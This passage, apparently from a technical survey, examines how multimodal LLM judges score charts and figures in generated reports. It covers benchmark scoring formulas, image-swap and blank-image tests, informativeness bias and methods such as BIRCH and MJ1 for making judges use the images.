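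The weights make this direct test almost irrelevant for charts. Take the claim that sales rose in every quarter, next to the chart that shows a fall. If the judge reads the chart properly, the accuracy score should be low and the item should fail. But suppose the judge wrongly gives 0.9 for accuracy, then contradicts that score by correctly answering the direct question with 0.11. With perfect formatting, the item still gets 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.11 = 0.82, because the wrong accuracy score has nine times the weight of the correct answer.

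Huang and colleagues have a reasonable motive for the 0.9 weight, since reading the data correctly matters more for a chart than for a photo. But a weight of 0.1 means that claim support can't change a chart's score by more than 0.1. The weighting also makes it important to sort charts from photos correctly. If the code treated the same chart as a photo, with a semantic alignment of 0.8, its score would fall from 0.82 to about 0.46.

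The published component scores also need careful reading, because each is an average over only the tasks to which it applied. OpenAI's o3-mini, which received no images, has an accuracy score of 90.00 based on six tasks. GPT-5 mini has the highest accuracy score in the benchmark, 94.23, but only 15.60 for claim support, and Gemini 3.1 Pro has 83.53 and 31.54. These gaps therefore do not show that systems read charts well and then make unsupported claims about them.

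Sourcing also affects the MOSAIC score, because the module runs only if the report has scored above zero for both writing quality and textual evidence. A report that interpreted every supplied chart correctly but cited no web pages would get zero for textual evidence, so the image check would never run and the report would get no credit for interpreting the charts either.

### An image count that never counts

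MMDR-Bench also contains a simpler measure of visuals, in the part of the writing score that deals with structure. The formula multiplies three terms:

required sections present × min(1, images / target) × structural adequacy

The target is one image per 350 words for research reports and one per 700 for other reports, with a minimum of one. A 3,500-word research report would need ten images for full marks. The code counts distinct image addresses without analyzing the images, so ten company logos would also earn full marks.

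Because of the capitalisation mismatch in its code, the evaluator never finds any required section, so the formula gives every report zero, leaving only the judge's own rating of the structure. Another rule gives structure more weight when required sections seem to be missing, so the mismatch also triggers that rule for every report. If the four parts of the writing score start with equal weights and nothing else adjusts them, structure's share rises from 25% to about 48%.

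The image count did not work, but it would have been a poor measure of integration, because it would have rewarded systems for adding pictures whether or not the text used them.

### Does the figure add anything?

A chart can match its paragraph and still be redundant. *A High Quality Dataset and Reliable Evaluation for Interleaved Image-Text Generation* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a score for image-text synergy, which is high when text and image each contribute to the answer and low when the image is irrelevant or the text merely describes it. The paper separately scores the completeness of the text, the content of the images and their visual quality.

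Their results show why synergy should be scored separately from image quality. Human experts rated images from the model BAGEL at 4.18 for quality, close to the best systems in the study, but gave its answers 2.81 for synergy. The gap was wider for D-DiT, with 3.29 for image quality and 0.37 for synergy, because its text barely answered the questions.

Synergy also seems hard to judge without training. GPT-4o and untrained QwenVL both differed more from the experts on synergy than on any of the other three scores. After training on 38,400 expert-scored answers, QwenVL's typical error on synergy fell from 1.20 to 0.67. The answers were illustrated responses to everyday questions, so a judge trained on them might not do as well on charts in a research report.

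The penalty for redundancy would also need some adjustment for reports. An analyst who writes "sales fell to 310,000 in the fourth quarter, as Figure 2 shows" is repeating part of the chart on purpose, so that readers know where to look. Under Figure-Context Integration, this guidance raises the score for narrative coherence, but a synergy judge could treat the same sentence as redundant. The penalty should probably apply to a paragraph that lists the value of every bar and not to one that states the chart's main point, but a general instruction to penalise redundancy does not make that distinction.

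### Writing the criteria before seeing the image

A judge that sees a figure and its paragraph together may find a connection between them because it was asked to look for one. *IntReal* (Yu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by having a model write the criteria first. The model reads the text and images before a given position and lists what the next image should show, without seeing it. A judge then checks the image against the list. For a recipe, the list might require that the onions already in the pan are still there and that the tomatoes have been added.

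Yu and colleagues call the resulting score Context Fidelity. They use it on travel guides, encyclopedia articles, tutorials and stories, and it separates models that produce similarly attractive pictures. Emu3.5 scored 81.20 for the look of its images and 65.60 for Context Fidelity, while SenseNova-U1-8B-MoT scored 79.60 and 87.29. Every pair of the study's seven metrics had a rank correlation below 0.42, so a high score on one metric is a fairly weak predictor of the others.

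The method would suit charts in one respect, because text about data often implies specific things that the chart should show. A model could turn the sentence "sales rose in every quarter" into the criterion "each bar is taller than the one before". The chart of electric vehicle sales would fail this criterion, which would show the evaluator that the chart and text disagree.

However, the method treats the text as correct. Here the correct chart fails because the paragraph is wrong, while an invented chart with four rising bars would pass. Evaluators would also have to include the text after the figure, where reports often interpret it. The criteria also could not give credit for useful information that appears only in the chart.

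### Which scores measure integration

Only some of these metrics test whether a figure and its text work together. The others measure whether figures are present, how polished they look or whether they have a source.

| Metric | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|
| Multimodal Composition | Presence and variety |
| Image count in the structure formula | Presence, but inactive |
| Figure Quality | Polish |
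| Figure Caption Quality | Fit between figure and caption, mixed with clarity |
| Chart-Source Consistency | Sourcing first, accuracy second |
| Figure-Context Integration | Integration, with little attention to contradictions |
| MOSAIC | Whether statements match the images |
| Image-text synergy | Whether text and image add to each other |
| Context Fidelity | Whether the image shows what the text leads readers to expect |

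Averaging across these categories can hide a failure to integrate images with text. *Illuminating Unified Multimodal Model for Free-form Interleaved Text-Image Generation* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) rates image-text accuracy separately from the quality of single images, image sequences and text. On visual question-answering tasks, Gemini 3 Pro scored 9.76 for single images but 2.00 for image-text accuracy, the lowest of the three systems tested. Its average over the four scores was still the highest, at 5.44.

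The same thing could happen with the chart of electric vehicle sales. If the chart is accurate, well drawn and properly cited, it could get 100 for Figure Quality even though its caption and paragraph both wrongly say that sales rose in every quarter. The caption ratings of 2, 5 and 9 from the earlier example give 53. Ratings of 9 for relevance, 9 for coherence and 5 for visual value give 77 for Figure-Context Integration. The judge reads the caption as part of the chart's claim, so it should find one contradiction with the source and give 90 for Chart-Source Consistency. The average of the four scores is 80. If the judge notices that the paragraph is wrong and lowers relevance from 9 to 3, the average is still 75.

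## Whether judges use the images they are shown

A chart included in the prompt may not affect the judge's score. In the electric vehicle example, a judge could find the paragraph fluent and specific and give the same score as it would have without the chart.

Researchers test whether a judge uses an image by removing it, blanking it, or swapping in an unrelated one, while leaving the text unchanged. If a judge gives a sales chart and its paragraph 9 out of 10, and still gives 9 when a photo of a beach replaces the chart, the image did not affect the score. Swapping is the strongest test because it gives the judge evidence that the text and image do not belong together, while a missing or blank image only removes information. Most of these experiments use short answers to questions about a single image rather than illustrated reports, because the correct answer is easier to establish.

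### Accuracy with and without the image

Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, gave judges a question about an image and two answers, and counted how often the judge picked the answer that human annotators preferred. They then repeated the comparisons without the image. The image reliance score is the difference:

image reliance score = accuracy with the image − accuracy without it

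On MLLM-as-a-Judge, a set of 7,756 comparisons, GPT-4o was right 66.45% of the time with images and 65.46% without them, a gain of 0.99 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 1.98 points from the images, and LLaVA-1.6-34B did slightly better without them. On VL-RewardBench, a harder set built from cases that smaller models get wrong, the largest gain was 4.02 points.

A low image reliance score can mean that the judge ignores the image or that the text alone is enough to identify the preferred answer. The second explanation cannot fully explain GPT-4o's result, because it was wrong in a third of the comparisons. The score also compares averages, which hides changes in individual verdicts. If the image corrected 10% of verdicts and made another 9% wrong, the score would be only 1 point even though the image changed 19% of verdicts.

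### The pull of the more informative answer

Zou and colleagues trace the problem to informativeness bias, the judge's preference for the answer with more explanation, facts or examples even when the image contradicts it. In one case, the judge compared two answers to a question about the name of a park in a photo. The correct answer was that the photo does not show the name, but the judge chose the answer that gave a name and described it as inscribed on a bench.

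To measure the bias, they had GPT-4o decide which of the two answers was more informative, without access to the image. Its choices matched those of human raters in over 90% of a sample. The annotators had preferred the more informative answer in about 68% of the comparisons and the less informative one in 32%. As a judge, GPT-4o was right in 85.3% of the first group and 26.3% of the second, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. The informativeness bias is the difference between these two accuracies, 59.0 points.

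A judge with this weakness can still look respectable if the more informative answer is usually the better one. On the original mix of cases, GPT-4o's accuracy works out as

0.68 × 85.3 + 0.32 × 26.3 ≈ 66.4%

If the more informative answer were wrong half the time, it would be

0.5 × 85.3 + 0.5 × 26.3 = 55.8%

When Zou and colleagues resampled the comparisons to get an even split, judges' accuracy did fall to around 55%, with 50% being pure chance.

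Length explains part of the bias but not most of it. When the shorter answers were padded to about the same length as the longer ones, without adding information, GPT-4o's bias was still 44.6 points. The definition assumes that a factual error decided every case in the 32%, which is less certain, because an annotator may prefer a plain answer simply for being direct. Still, images helped judges more in this group than in the other, as we would expect if correctness usually decided the annotators' choice. The bias also grew by up to 18.6 points when judges had no image, so the images had some effect even where overall accuracy barely changed.

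The judges in this study are old (GPT-4o dates from 2024, and some of the LLaVA models are older), so its exact numbers probably do not apply to current systems.

### Seeing the evidence without applying it

Poor vision explains only some of the judges' errors. When Zou and colleagues asked the same models the original question directly, the models often answered it correctly but then, as judges, chose an answer that contradicted their own. The paper gives examples of this but no overall rate.

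Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, do report rates. They altered a visual detail in correct responses, such as a colour or a count, while keeping the reasoning plausible, and had judges compare each altered response with its original. Whenever a judge failed to prefer the correct response, they checked whether the judge could answer the visual question on its own.

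| Judge | All errors | Also misread the image when asked directly | Read it correctly when asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.5% | 14.0% | 16.4% |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 23.5% | 9.4% | 14.1% |

In more than half of their errors, then, the judges had the necessary visual ability but did not use it. Both judges are small models, and a correct answer to one question is only a proxy for having read the image properly. The distinction still matters in practice because a model with better vision may also make this kind of error. The judges did much better when the altered response contained not just a false detail but also bad reasoning, which gave them something to object to in the text.

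*The Cost of Language* (Paruchuri, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) raises the possibility that judges underuse images because they lean too heavily on text. The study replaced the internal representation of each piece of text or image with the centre of a cluster of similar pieces, which keeps the general type and discards the detail. Across seven models and six visual tasks, accuracy fell by 25.9 points when the text lost detail and by 6.5 points when the image did. However, the text included the question and the answer options, so removing its detail also made the task harder to follow. The models were also answering questions rather than judging, so the result is at most consistent with this explanation.

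### Black and mismatched images

*MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tested 26 models, many of them newer, with a wider range of changes. Its 1,804 samples come from 29 existing datasets, and 322 of the samples (18%) are charts, plots, diagrams or tables. The judge scores a response from 1 to 10, then scores the same response again after one of nine changes to its prompt.

Five of the changes should lower the score:

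- a black image replaces the real one
- the question disappears
- the question disappears and the image turns black
- an unrelated question replaces the real one
- an unrelated image replaces the real one

The other four should make no difference. They add a description of the image to the question, add an irrelevant image to a text-only task, alter the image's appearance, or print words from the question on the image.

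For the five damaging changes, Lee and colleagues measure Bias-Deviation. If y is the first score and ŷ the second, each response gets

max(0, y − ŷ) / (y − 1)

and Bias-Deviation is the average. The denominator is the largest possible drop, since the lowest score is 1, and responses that started at 1 do not count. Suppose three responses first score 9, 7 and 5, and then 5, 7 and 6 with a black image. The first lost 4 of a possible 8 points, which gives 0.5. The second did not change and the third went up, so both get 0. Bias-Deviation is 0.5 / 3, or about 0.17.

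A value of 1 means that every score fell to the minimum, and 0 means that none fell. Because increases count as zero, random variation can only raise the value, so even a judge that ignored images would score slightly above 0. For the four harmless changes, a companion measure called Bias-Conformity is instead 1 when scores do not change.

These are the Bias-Deviation results for some of the stronger judges, all using extended reasoning:

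| Judge | Black image | Unrelated image | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.296 | 1.000 |
| o3 | 0.276 | 0.337 | 0.986 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.680 | 0.959 | 0.987 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.751 | 0.904 | 1.000 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.912 | 0.955 | 0.982 |
| Average of all models and settings | 0.287 | 0.516 | 0.976 |

If every response had started at 10, a black image would have lowered its score by an average of 1.7 points with GPT-5.1 as the judge and 8.2 points with Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5.1 gave every response the minimum score when the question did not match. It was strict when comparing one text with another, but often failed to check the text against the image. General ability does not explain the difference, since GPT-5.1 and o3 were both leading models that reasoned at high effort. A given model usually did better with reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, scored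 0.680 for black images with reasoning and 0.539 without it.

One published case resembles checking a report. The question required adding figures from a budget document and comparing the sum with the stated total. Lee and colleagues replaced the document with a photo of elephants. The judge wrote that the image was unrelated but that this did not affect the task, then assessed whether the response's arithmetic was internally consistent, although it could not check whether the figures were real.

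A black image does not make a response wrong, so a sensible judge might decline to score it. A test that demands a number does not allow this, so Lee and colleagues repeated the experiment with three judges that could answer "N/A". GPT-5 mini did so for only 8.8% of the responses with a black image, and Qwen3-VL-8B for 16.1%. On the rest, their Bias-Deviation was still just 0.12 and 0.16, respectively. When the question was missing too, they answered "N/A" 87.3% and 95.6% of the time. These judges could recognise an empty prompt, but they usually gave a score if they had a question and a plausible response.

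The results for harmless changes are harder to interpret. Average Bias-Conformity was 0.835 when the image's appearance changed, but some of these changes mirrored the image or turned it upside down. Flipping an image might not matter for a photo of a dog, but it makes a chart's labels hard to read, so a judge could reasonably change its score.

The two main report benchmarks use judges close to those in the table. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the main judge in MMDR-Bench, responded strongly to missing and mismatched images. TVIR-Bench uses GPT-5.2, the direct successor of GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1's weakness may not persist in GPT-5.2, but it is a good reason to run the same test on GPT-5.2 before relying on its scores for figures.

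### Judges released later in 2026

The newest evidence on whether judges use images at all is more encouraging. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 judges, including GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The main set has 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to provoke hallucinations. For each question, the judge accepts or rejects one candidate answer, and 84 of these answers are right and 96 are wrong. When 11 of the judges received blank images, they became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and condition.

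But a few sentences of supporting text could undo much of the benefit. Cai and colleagues kept the image, question and answer the same and added a plausible explanation. On average, judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers given without an explanation, 29.7% of those with a short justification and 28.6% of those with step-by-step reasoning. On the chart questions, the short justification lowered the rejection rate by 8.2 percentage points from 43.8%. When an explanation was added to wrong answers that judges had first called "definitely incorrect", they accepted 36% to 39% of them.

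The explanations made judges more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. With a short justification, they wrongly rejected 12.6% of right answers, down from 23.3%, but accepted many more wrong ones. The two effects nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy dropped by less than 2 points. An evaluator who tracked only accuracy would barely notice the increase in accepted errors.

Judges became lenient when the extra text supported the specific answer they were judging, the way a paragraph normally supports the chart it discusses. Generic filler made them slightly stricter, and an explanation taken from a different question made them much stricter.

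Two judges rejected more wrong answers when the answers came with a short justification. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rejection rate rose from 61.5% without an explanation to 67.7% with one, and GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 28.1% to 38.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best of the newer judges at catching wrong answers, but it still missed more than 30% of them in both conditions. These questions were hard, and the wrong answers were mistakes that another model had made naturally. On 70 easy questions with deliberately wrong answers, judges rejected 84% of the answers without an explanation and 77% with a persuasive one.

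*It's Not What the Image Shows* (Omar, Jabarin and colleagues, September 2026) complicates the idea of swapping images. The experiment used 200 sentences containing phrases that can be literal or figurative, such as "kicked the bucket". Thirteen judges, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, were told to ignore any image and classify each phrase from the sentence alone.

Adding an image that matched the sentence's meaning changed 20.5% of the labels, and adding one that showed the opposite meaning changed 19.4%. For GPT-5.2, the percentages were 10.0% and 9.1%. If the judges had been using what the images showed, the image with the opposite meaning should have moved labels towards that meaning. Where the two images led to different labels, only 37% of the differences were in that direction. Agreement with human annotators stayed at about 54% throughout.

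So a verdict can change because an image is present, whatever the image contains. Counting changed verdicts would overstate how much a judge uses its images. A sound test needs to specify which way the score should move, such as down when a chart no longer matches its paragraph. The 54% average is also a real example of the weakness in the image reliance score, because it stayed flat while many individual labels changed.

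### Correcting the answers before comparing them

BIRCH, the remedy that Zou and colleagues propose, puts the image check ahead of the comparison:

1. The judge goes through both answers and corrects or removes whatever the image does not support. An answer that identifies a plane as a Boeing 747 might become one that mentions a commercial airliner of unknown model.
2. It merges the corrected answers into a single reference text.
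3. It compares each original answer with the reference.

GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 66.45% to 75.78% on MLLM-as-a-Judge and from 61.12% to 66.95% on VL-RewardBench. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.7 points on the first and 3.9 on the second. LLaVA-1.6-34B, which has weaker vision, gained about 3 points on each benchmark. The extra step roughly doubled the time per comparison in one measurement.

Two simpler methods did not work for GPT-4o. When it first wrote its own answer to use as the reference, it rejected true details that its answer did not mention, and overall accuracy fell to 65.14%. When it first wrote a caption of the image, accuracy was 65.79%. A caption written without seeing the answers often omits the detail in dispute.

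BIRCH reduces the bias but does not remove it. In cases where the annotators preferred the less informative answer, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 26.3% to 45.3%, a large gain but still below chance. The correction step can also introduce errors. In one case, an answer gave 5.2 million instead of the correct 5,200 million, and the judge copied the wrong number into its reference. Such errors would be serious in a report full of charts.

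### Describing the image first

In *MJ1*, Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026) change the order in which the judge works. The judge first describes each image, then lists the claims in each response, checks them against its descriptions, applies the grading criteria and finally gives scores. They reason that models attend less to an image as their own output grows longer, so a judge that starts with the text may hardly use the image by the time it gives a score.

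With an untrained Qwen model, this prompt raised accuracy from 62.4% to 66.2% on judging image edits and from 53.4% to 55.1% on visual reasoning. Each test had 500 samples, so the second gain is only eight or nine more correct verdicts and could be noise.

Training made a much bigger difference. Kumar and colleagues rewarded a model for choosing the right response and for keeping its preference when the two responses swapped places. The resulting judge, MJ1, uses only 3 billion parameters at a time. It scored 77.0% on Multimodal RewardBench 2, a set of 4,000 comparisons, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's 76.3%. On outputs that interleave text and images, the category closest to an illustrated report, MJ1 scored 73.5%, behind Gemini 3 Pro at 76.4% and GPT-5 at 74.4%. It still beat the model it was trained from by 16 points in this category, even though its training data covered only image generation,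 image editing and visual reasoning.

Kumar and colleagues also ran the blank and swapped image tests on the untrained model with their prompt. Accuracy fell towards chance in both tests, so the model was using the real images. Its preferences were less consistent when the images were swapped than when they were blank. The researchers suggest that a wrong image produces descriptions that contradict the claims, whereas with a blank image the model can invent observations that happen to fit. A judge's written observations therefore don't prove that it used the image.

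### Instructions and training

Plain instructions are the simplest remedy, but their effects are uneven. When Lee and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to inspect the question, image and response in turn before scoring, its Bias-Deviation rose from 0.111 to 0.372 for black images and from 0.183 to 0.399 for unrelated ones. However, its score for penalising unrelated questions fell from 0.995 to 0.852. Cai and colleagues found that an instruction to judge conservatively raised the rejection of wrong answers by 22.7 points for Gemma 3 12B but lowered it by 1.0 point for InternVL3.5-8B. Evaluators would have to test such an instruction on the judge they plan to use before adopting it.

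Park and colleagues trained Flex-Judge on the kind of error they had measured. They taught it to rank a correct response first, one with a false visual detail second, and one with both a false visual detail and bad reasoning third. The training cut its errors from 23.5% to 14.3%. Cases where the judge could read the image but did not apply what it read fell from 14.1% to 7.6%, a bigger improvement than in cases where it misread the image.

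### From answers about images to illustrated documents

In most of these experiments, the judge assesses only the text, against an image that is correct by definition. In a generated report, the chart is also under review and may itself be wrong.

This limits how far the remedies carry over. On the electric vehicle page, a judge using BIRCH should change "rose in every quarter" to match the falling chart, and would then see that the original paragraph was false. But if the paragraph were right and the agent had plotted the wrong numbers, the same procedure would change an accurate paragraph to match a false chart, unless the judge also had the cited source.

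The bias may also be worse in documents, because a paragraph in a report states a claim and argues for it together. When Cai and colleagues merged each answer and its explanation into one passage, the explanation raised the average rating of wrong answers by 0.20 to 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.14 when the two were separate.

Some evidence from text with embedded images suggests that models do use the images. In *NoteVQA* (2026), a large Qwen model answered questions about illustrated paragraphs. On questions designed to depend on an image, it was right 97.0% of the time with the images in place and 20.7% with the text alone. The 97.0% is high partly because the researchers had dropped questions that the model could not answer with the full input. Still, a current model can evidently use images inside running text when a question directs it to them. A judge asked to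 rate coherence from 1 to 10 gets no such direction, so it would probably do better with narrow instructions, such as comparing each stated trend with the chart.

Evaluators could run the swap test on report judges by taking the TVIR-Bench prompt for Figure-Context Integration, replacing the sales chart with one from an unrelated report, and leaving the passage unchanged. The rating for contextual relevance should drop to the bottom of the scale. If it stays near 9 across many swaps, the judge is grading the passage rather than how well the chart fits it.

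## Errors in charts, tables and cross-references that judges miss

A judge that responds to its images can still miss a specific error in one of them, for different reasons. In the electric vehicle report, the judge might misread the last bar as 370,000 instead of 310,000 and so accept the claim that sales rose in every quarter. It might read the bar correctly but give the paragraph full marks because the argument sounds reasonable. Or it might notice the conflict but leave the score unchanged because the rubric covers only the chart's legibility. A sharper image or a stronger model should help the judge read the bar correctly, and better prompts or training should make it less likely to ignore the conflict. The rubric has to be changed if it doesn't cover the error.

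When a judge misses an error, researchers need further tests to find out why. Park and colleagues, as described above, asked the judge directly about the visual detail it had got wrong. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) describes a more elaborate design. The experimenters insert one false visual claim, such as a wrong chart value or axis reading, into a chain of reasoning and keep the rest of the text consistent with it. In another version of the same example, every visual claim is true but one step does not follow from the ones before it. If a judge catches the bad step but misses the false value, its problem is with the image rather than with finding errors in general. The experimenters also edit the image to make the false claim true. If the judge's verdict stays the same, the judge is not using that detail.

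Planted errors are easy to produce, and Park and colleagues note that models are better at creating a subtle visual error on request than at detecting one. But planted errors can be more obvious than the mistakes people and models make naturally, so the best evidence comes from tests that include both kinds.

### Misread values, labels and table cells

The simplest error is a wrong number, such as a table cell that reads 370,000 where the chart shows 310,000. *ChartNet* (Kondic, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GPT-4o judges such errors. Its dataset contains 1.5 million synthetic charts, and one task is to reconstruct a chart's data table from the image alone. GPT-4o received the chart, the correct table and the reconstructed table, and rated the reconstruction from 0 to 1. Human annotators used the same rubric to rate about 100 reconstructed tables from each of three models.

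GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.86 with the human ratings on tables from the strongest model and 0.62 on tables from the weakest, where it rated poor tables more leniently than the annotators did. It was still good enough to rank the three models in the same order as the humans did. It is less suitable for deciding whether a particular table is safe to publish, because it is lenient on the tables with the most errors.

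GPT-4o also had the correct table to compare against, which most judges of generated reports lack. Without it, GPT-4o would have been checking other models' readings against its own, which are unreliable. It scored only 46.7 out of 100 when it had to reconstruct tables itself.

The choice of judge matters a great deal for questions about charts. *Judging the Judges* (Laskar, Islam and Mahbub, 2025) tested 13 open models as judges of chart comprehension and reasoning. Some agreed with GPT-4's judgments about 80% of the time, while others agreed less than 10% of the time. Rates that low probably reflect more than difficulty reading the charts, and the study also found problems with answer order and length. Because the study measured agreement with GPT-4, a judge would score better for missing an error that GPT-4 also missed.

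MMDR-Bench's MOSAIC module checks whether an image supports a statement. In an audit by Huang and colleagues, two blinded raters gave the highest rating to all 13 statements that this check had classed as supported. This is mildly encouraging, but the sample is small. If one in five accepted statements were false, a sample of 13 would still contain no false ones about 5% of the time.

### Misleading design

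A chart can mislead even when every number in it is right. In the earlier example, the vertical axis of the sales chart starts at 290,000, so a reader could easily conclude that sales collapsed.

Multimodal models can be misled by deceptive charts. *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations* (Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2025) found that models' accuracy on questions about misleading charts fell, on average, to the level of random guessing. *Unmasking Deceptive Visuals* (2025) tested 16 models on more than 3,000 multiple-choice questions about deceptive charts and also found serious limitations. Both studies tested question answering rather than judging, and newer models may do better. Still, a judge that misreads a chart because of its axis will probably accept a paragraph that makes the same mistake.

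*VisJudge-Bench* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares LLM judges' scores with human scores, using charts and dashboards collected from the web. Three crowd workers scored each of the 3,090 images from 1 to 5 on six qualities, and three experts reviewed the scores and settled disagreements. On a test set of 648 images, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of only 0.428 with the human scores and differed from them by an average of 0.553 points.

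One of the six qualities is data fidelity, which covers truncated axes, distorted scales and similar tricks. Claude 4 Sonnet differed most from the human scores on this quality, with an average error of 0.841 points. The paper's own judge, trained on 2,163 of the scored images, reached a correlation of 0.687 and an average error of 0.421 across all qualities. Training evidently helps, but some of the gain may come from learning the annotators' taste in colour and style, because three of the six qualities are aesthetic.

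Even a perfect score on this benchmark would not show that a judge can spot false data. Xie and colleagues define fidelity by what is visible in the picture, because the source data for images from the web is usually unavailable. A judge could therefore follow the rubric correctly and give 5 out of 5 to a sales chart with invented numbers and an undistorted axis.

Kondic and colleagues' cleaning of their dataset gives the clearest estimate of how many faulty charts a judge catches. They asked Pixtral Large eight questions about each chart, covering missing data, labels, legends, misleading colours or sizes, wrong titles, inconsistent scales and other faults. They then removed the 36.5% of charts it flagged. In a hand-checked sample of 3,157 charts, 14.9% had faults that affected readability before this filtering and 5.9% did afterwards.

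These percentages allow a rough calculation for 1,000 charts:

- About 149 are faulty before filtering.
- The filter removes 365 charts and keeps 635.
- About 37 of the 635 are still faulty, so the filter caught about 112, or 75% of the faulty charts.
- The other 253 charts it removed had no fault that the annotators counted.

The filter thus caught three quarters of the faulty charts but rejected about 30% of the good ones. That is acceptable for building a training set, where losing a good chart matters little, but a judge that rejected 30% of the good charts in a report would be hard to trust. The calculation combines all faults, so it does not give a separate rate for misleading axes.

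A judge may also stop checking too early. *ChartJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges of charts that models produce by writing code, gives three examples. One judge preferred a chart for its explicit labels but overlooked that its text overlapped and was harder to read. Another accepted a copy of a chart with incomplete data. In the third case, the judge confirmed a requested edit but missed unrequested changes elsewhere in the chart. In the same study, taking the majority verdict from up to nine runs of a judge helped some proprietary models, but not consistently, perhaps because a judge that skips a check once tends to skip it every time.

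### A chart that contradicts text or another figure elsewhere

In a long report, a false claim and the chart that disproves it may be pages apart. In *EvidFuse*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace many contradictions to the order in which systems produce text and charts. Some systems write the text first, so they make claims about charts that do not exist yet, while others draw the charts first but often leave it unclear which figure supports which claim. Their own system requests charts as it writes, and they evaluate it by checking whether each chart supports the text paired with it. This is a sensible test, but it would miss a false claim about the same chart in the executive summary.

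People make these mistakes too, and peer reviewers sometimes catch them. Selch, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *PRISMM-Bench*, report that reviewers had flagged at least one inconsistency between parts of the paper in 17.0% of submissions to ICLR 2025, a large machine learning conference. They collected 384 such cases from 353 papers and turned them into multiple-choice questions. In the main task, the model sees part or all of a paper and picks the correct description of the inconsistency from four options. These are the results for the two best models:

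| What the model saw | GPT-5, high reasoning | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Only the conflicting parts | 63.8% | 65.9% |
| The full pages containing them | 58.1% | 54.7% |
| The whole paper | 46.9% | 39.8% |

Random guessing would give 25%. If GPT-5 guessed whenever it did not know the answer, a score of 46.9% would mean it knew about 29% of the answers. Some of the decline may come from the format, because Selch and colleagues tiled each paper's pages into five large images, which can make small labels harder to read.

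With ordinary answer options, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose correctly 57.6% of the time without seeing any of the paper, apparently because the wording and length of the options gave hints. Rewriting the options in a structured format cut this to 34.0%, and the results in the table use that format. These errors are evidently hard for people too. Eight researchers who took a small version of the test with ordinary options scored 27.5% without the paper, 77.5% with the conflicting parts and 65.0% with the whole paper.

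The best score was higher for contradictions between two figures or tables. Selch and colleagues showed models one figure or table and asked them to pick the one that contradicted it from four candidates. GPT-5 with high reasoning was right in 70.3% of 192 cases. Model size did not reliably predict performance, since Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters scored 63.5% and InternVL3 with 78 billion scored 45.3%.

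All of these questions reveal that an inconsistency exists, which a judge reading a report would not know. In *When Figures Disagree with Text*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked six models to review the complete PDFs of 31 papers from PRISMM-Bench, without telling them that anything was wrong. In one paper, a caption describes one part of a system as taking text as input, but the diagram shows a photograph going into it.

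Of 1,445 reviews, 60.6% mentioned the flawed figure or table, but only 3.3% identified the contradiction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 37 of the 47 reviews that identified it. In the 25 papers with a comparable figure or table nearby, reviews mentioned the flawed one 57.9% of the time and the other 53.6% of the time, so a mention was not a sign of suspicion.

In a second experiment with the same papers and models, Zhang and colleagues changed the request to see what would help:

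| What the request included | Reviews that identified the contradiction |
|---|---|
| Only a request for a review | 4.3% |
| An instruction to check for contradictions | 7.0% |
| The name of the flawed figure, without saying it was flawed | 20.4% |
| Both the name and the instruction | 17.2% |
| Three figures that the model had chosen to check, and the instruction | 4.8% |

Naming the figure made a large difference, while the instruction had no clear effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 again did best, identifying 45.2% of the contradictions when it was told which figure to check, though this is based on only 31 reviews. When models chose the figures themselves, they ranked them by importance to the paper's claims, and the flawed figure was in their top three only 34% of the time. Ranking figures by how likely they were to conflict with the text might work better, but Zhang and colleagues did not test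 this.

About four in five reviews still missed the contradiction when the request named the right figure. Many of these criticised that figure for the wrong reason. The true success rates are probably lower than those in the table. Two language models, one newer than any of the reviewers, judged which reviews succeeded. When two authors checked 19 of the successes from the first experiment, they both confirmed only 10.

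Sending a judge one figure at a time, rather than the whole report, tells it where to look, which is the only thing that clearly helped in these results. But the prompt must also include the text that conflicts with the figure. A judge that reads the whole report without its images has the text but not the figures. In 20 of the papers, the evidence of the contradiction was visible only in the figure. Models that received only the text of these papers found none of the contradictions in 120 reviews. They found 1.7% when given the rendered pages and 15.8% when the figure was also named.

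Evaluators also should not measure a judge's ability by how often it reports contradictions. A separate panel of models found that 36.0% of the text-only reviews claimed a contradiction, whether or not it was the documented one. Only 2.2% of the text-only reviews identified the documented contradiction.

A judge's complaints are easier to check if the prompt requires it to quote the exact sentence at fault, because a person can compare that sentence with the chart in seconds. *THEMIS* (2026), a benchmark of fraud detection in scientific papers, uses a prompt in which the model classifies the text as consistent with the figure, numerically inconsistent, inconsistent in trend, or too unclear to judge. The model must also copy out every inconsistent sentence. For example, "sales rose in every quarter" would be a trend inconsistency if the chart showed a fall, and "sales reached 370,000 in the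 fourth quarter" would be a numerical one if the chart showed a different number.

### A figure attached to the wrong claim

A report can describe each of its figures correctly and still use the wrong one as evidence. It might support a claim about sales with a chart of charging stations, for example. In MMDR-Bench, this error is one of five categories that Huang and colleagues use to sort reports that misinterpreted the images they were given:

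| Category | Example from the electric vehicle report |
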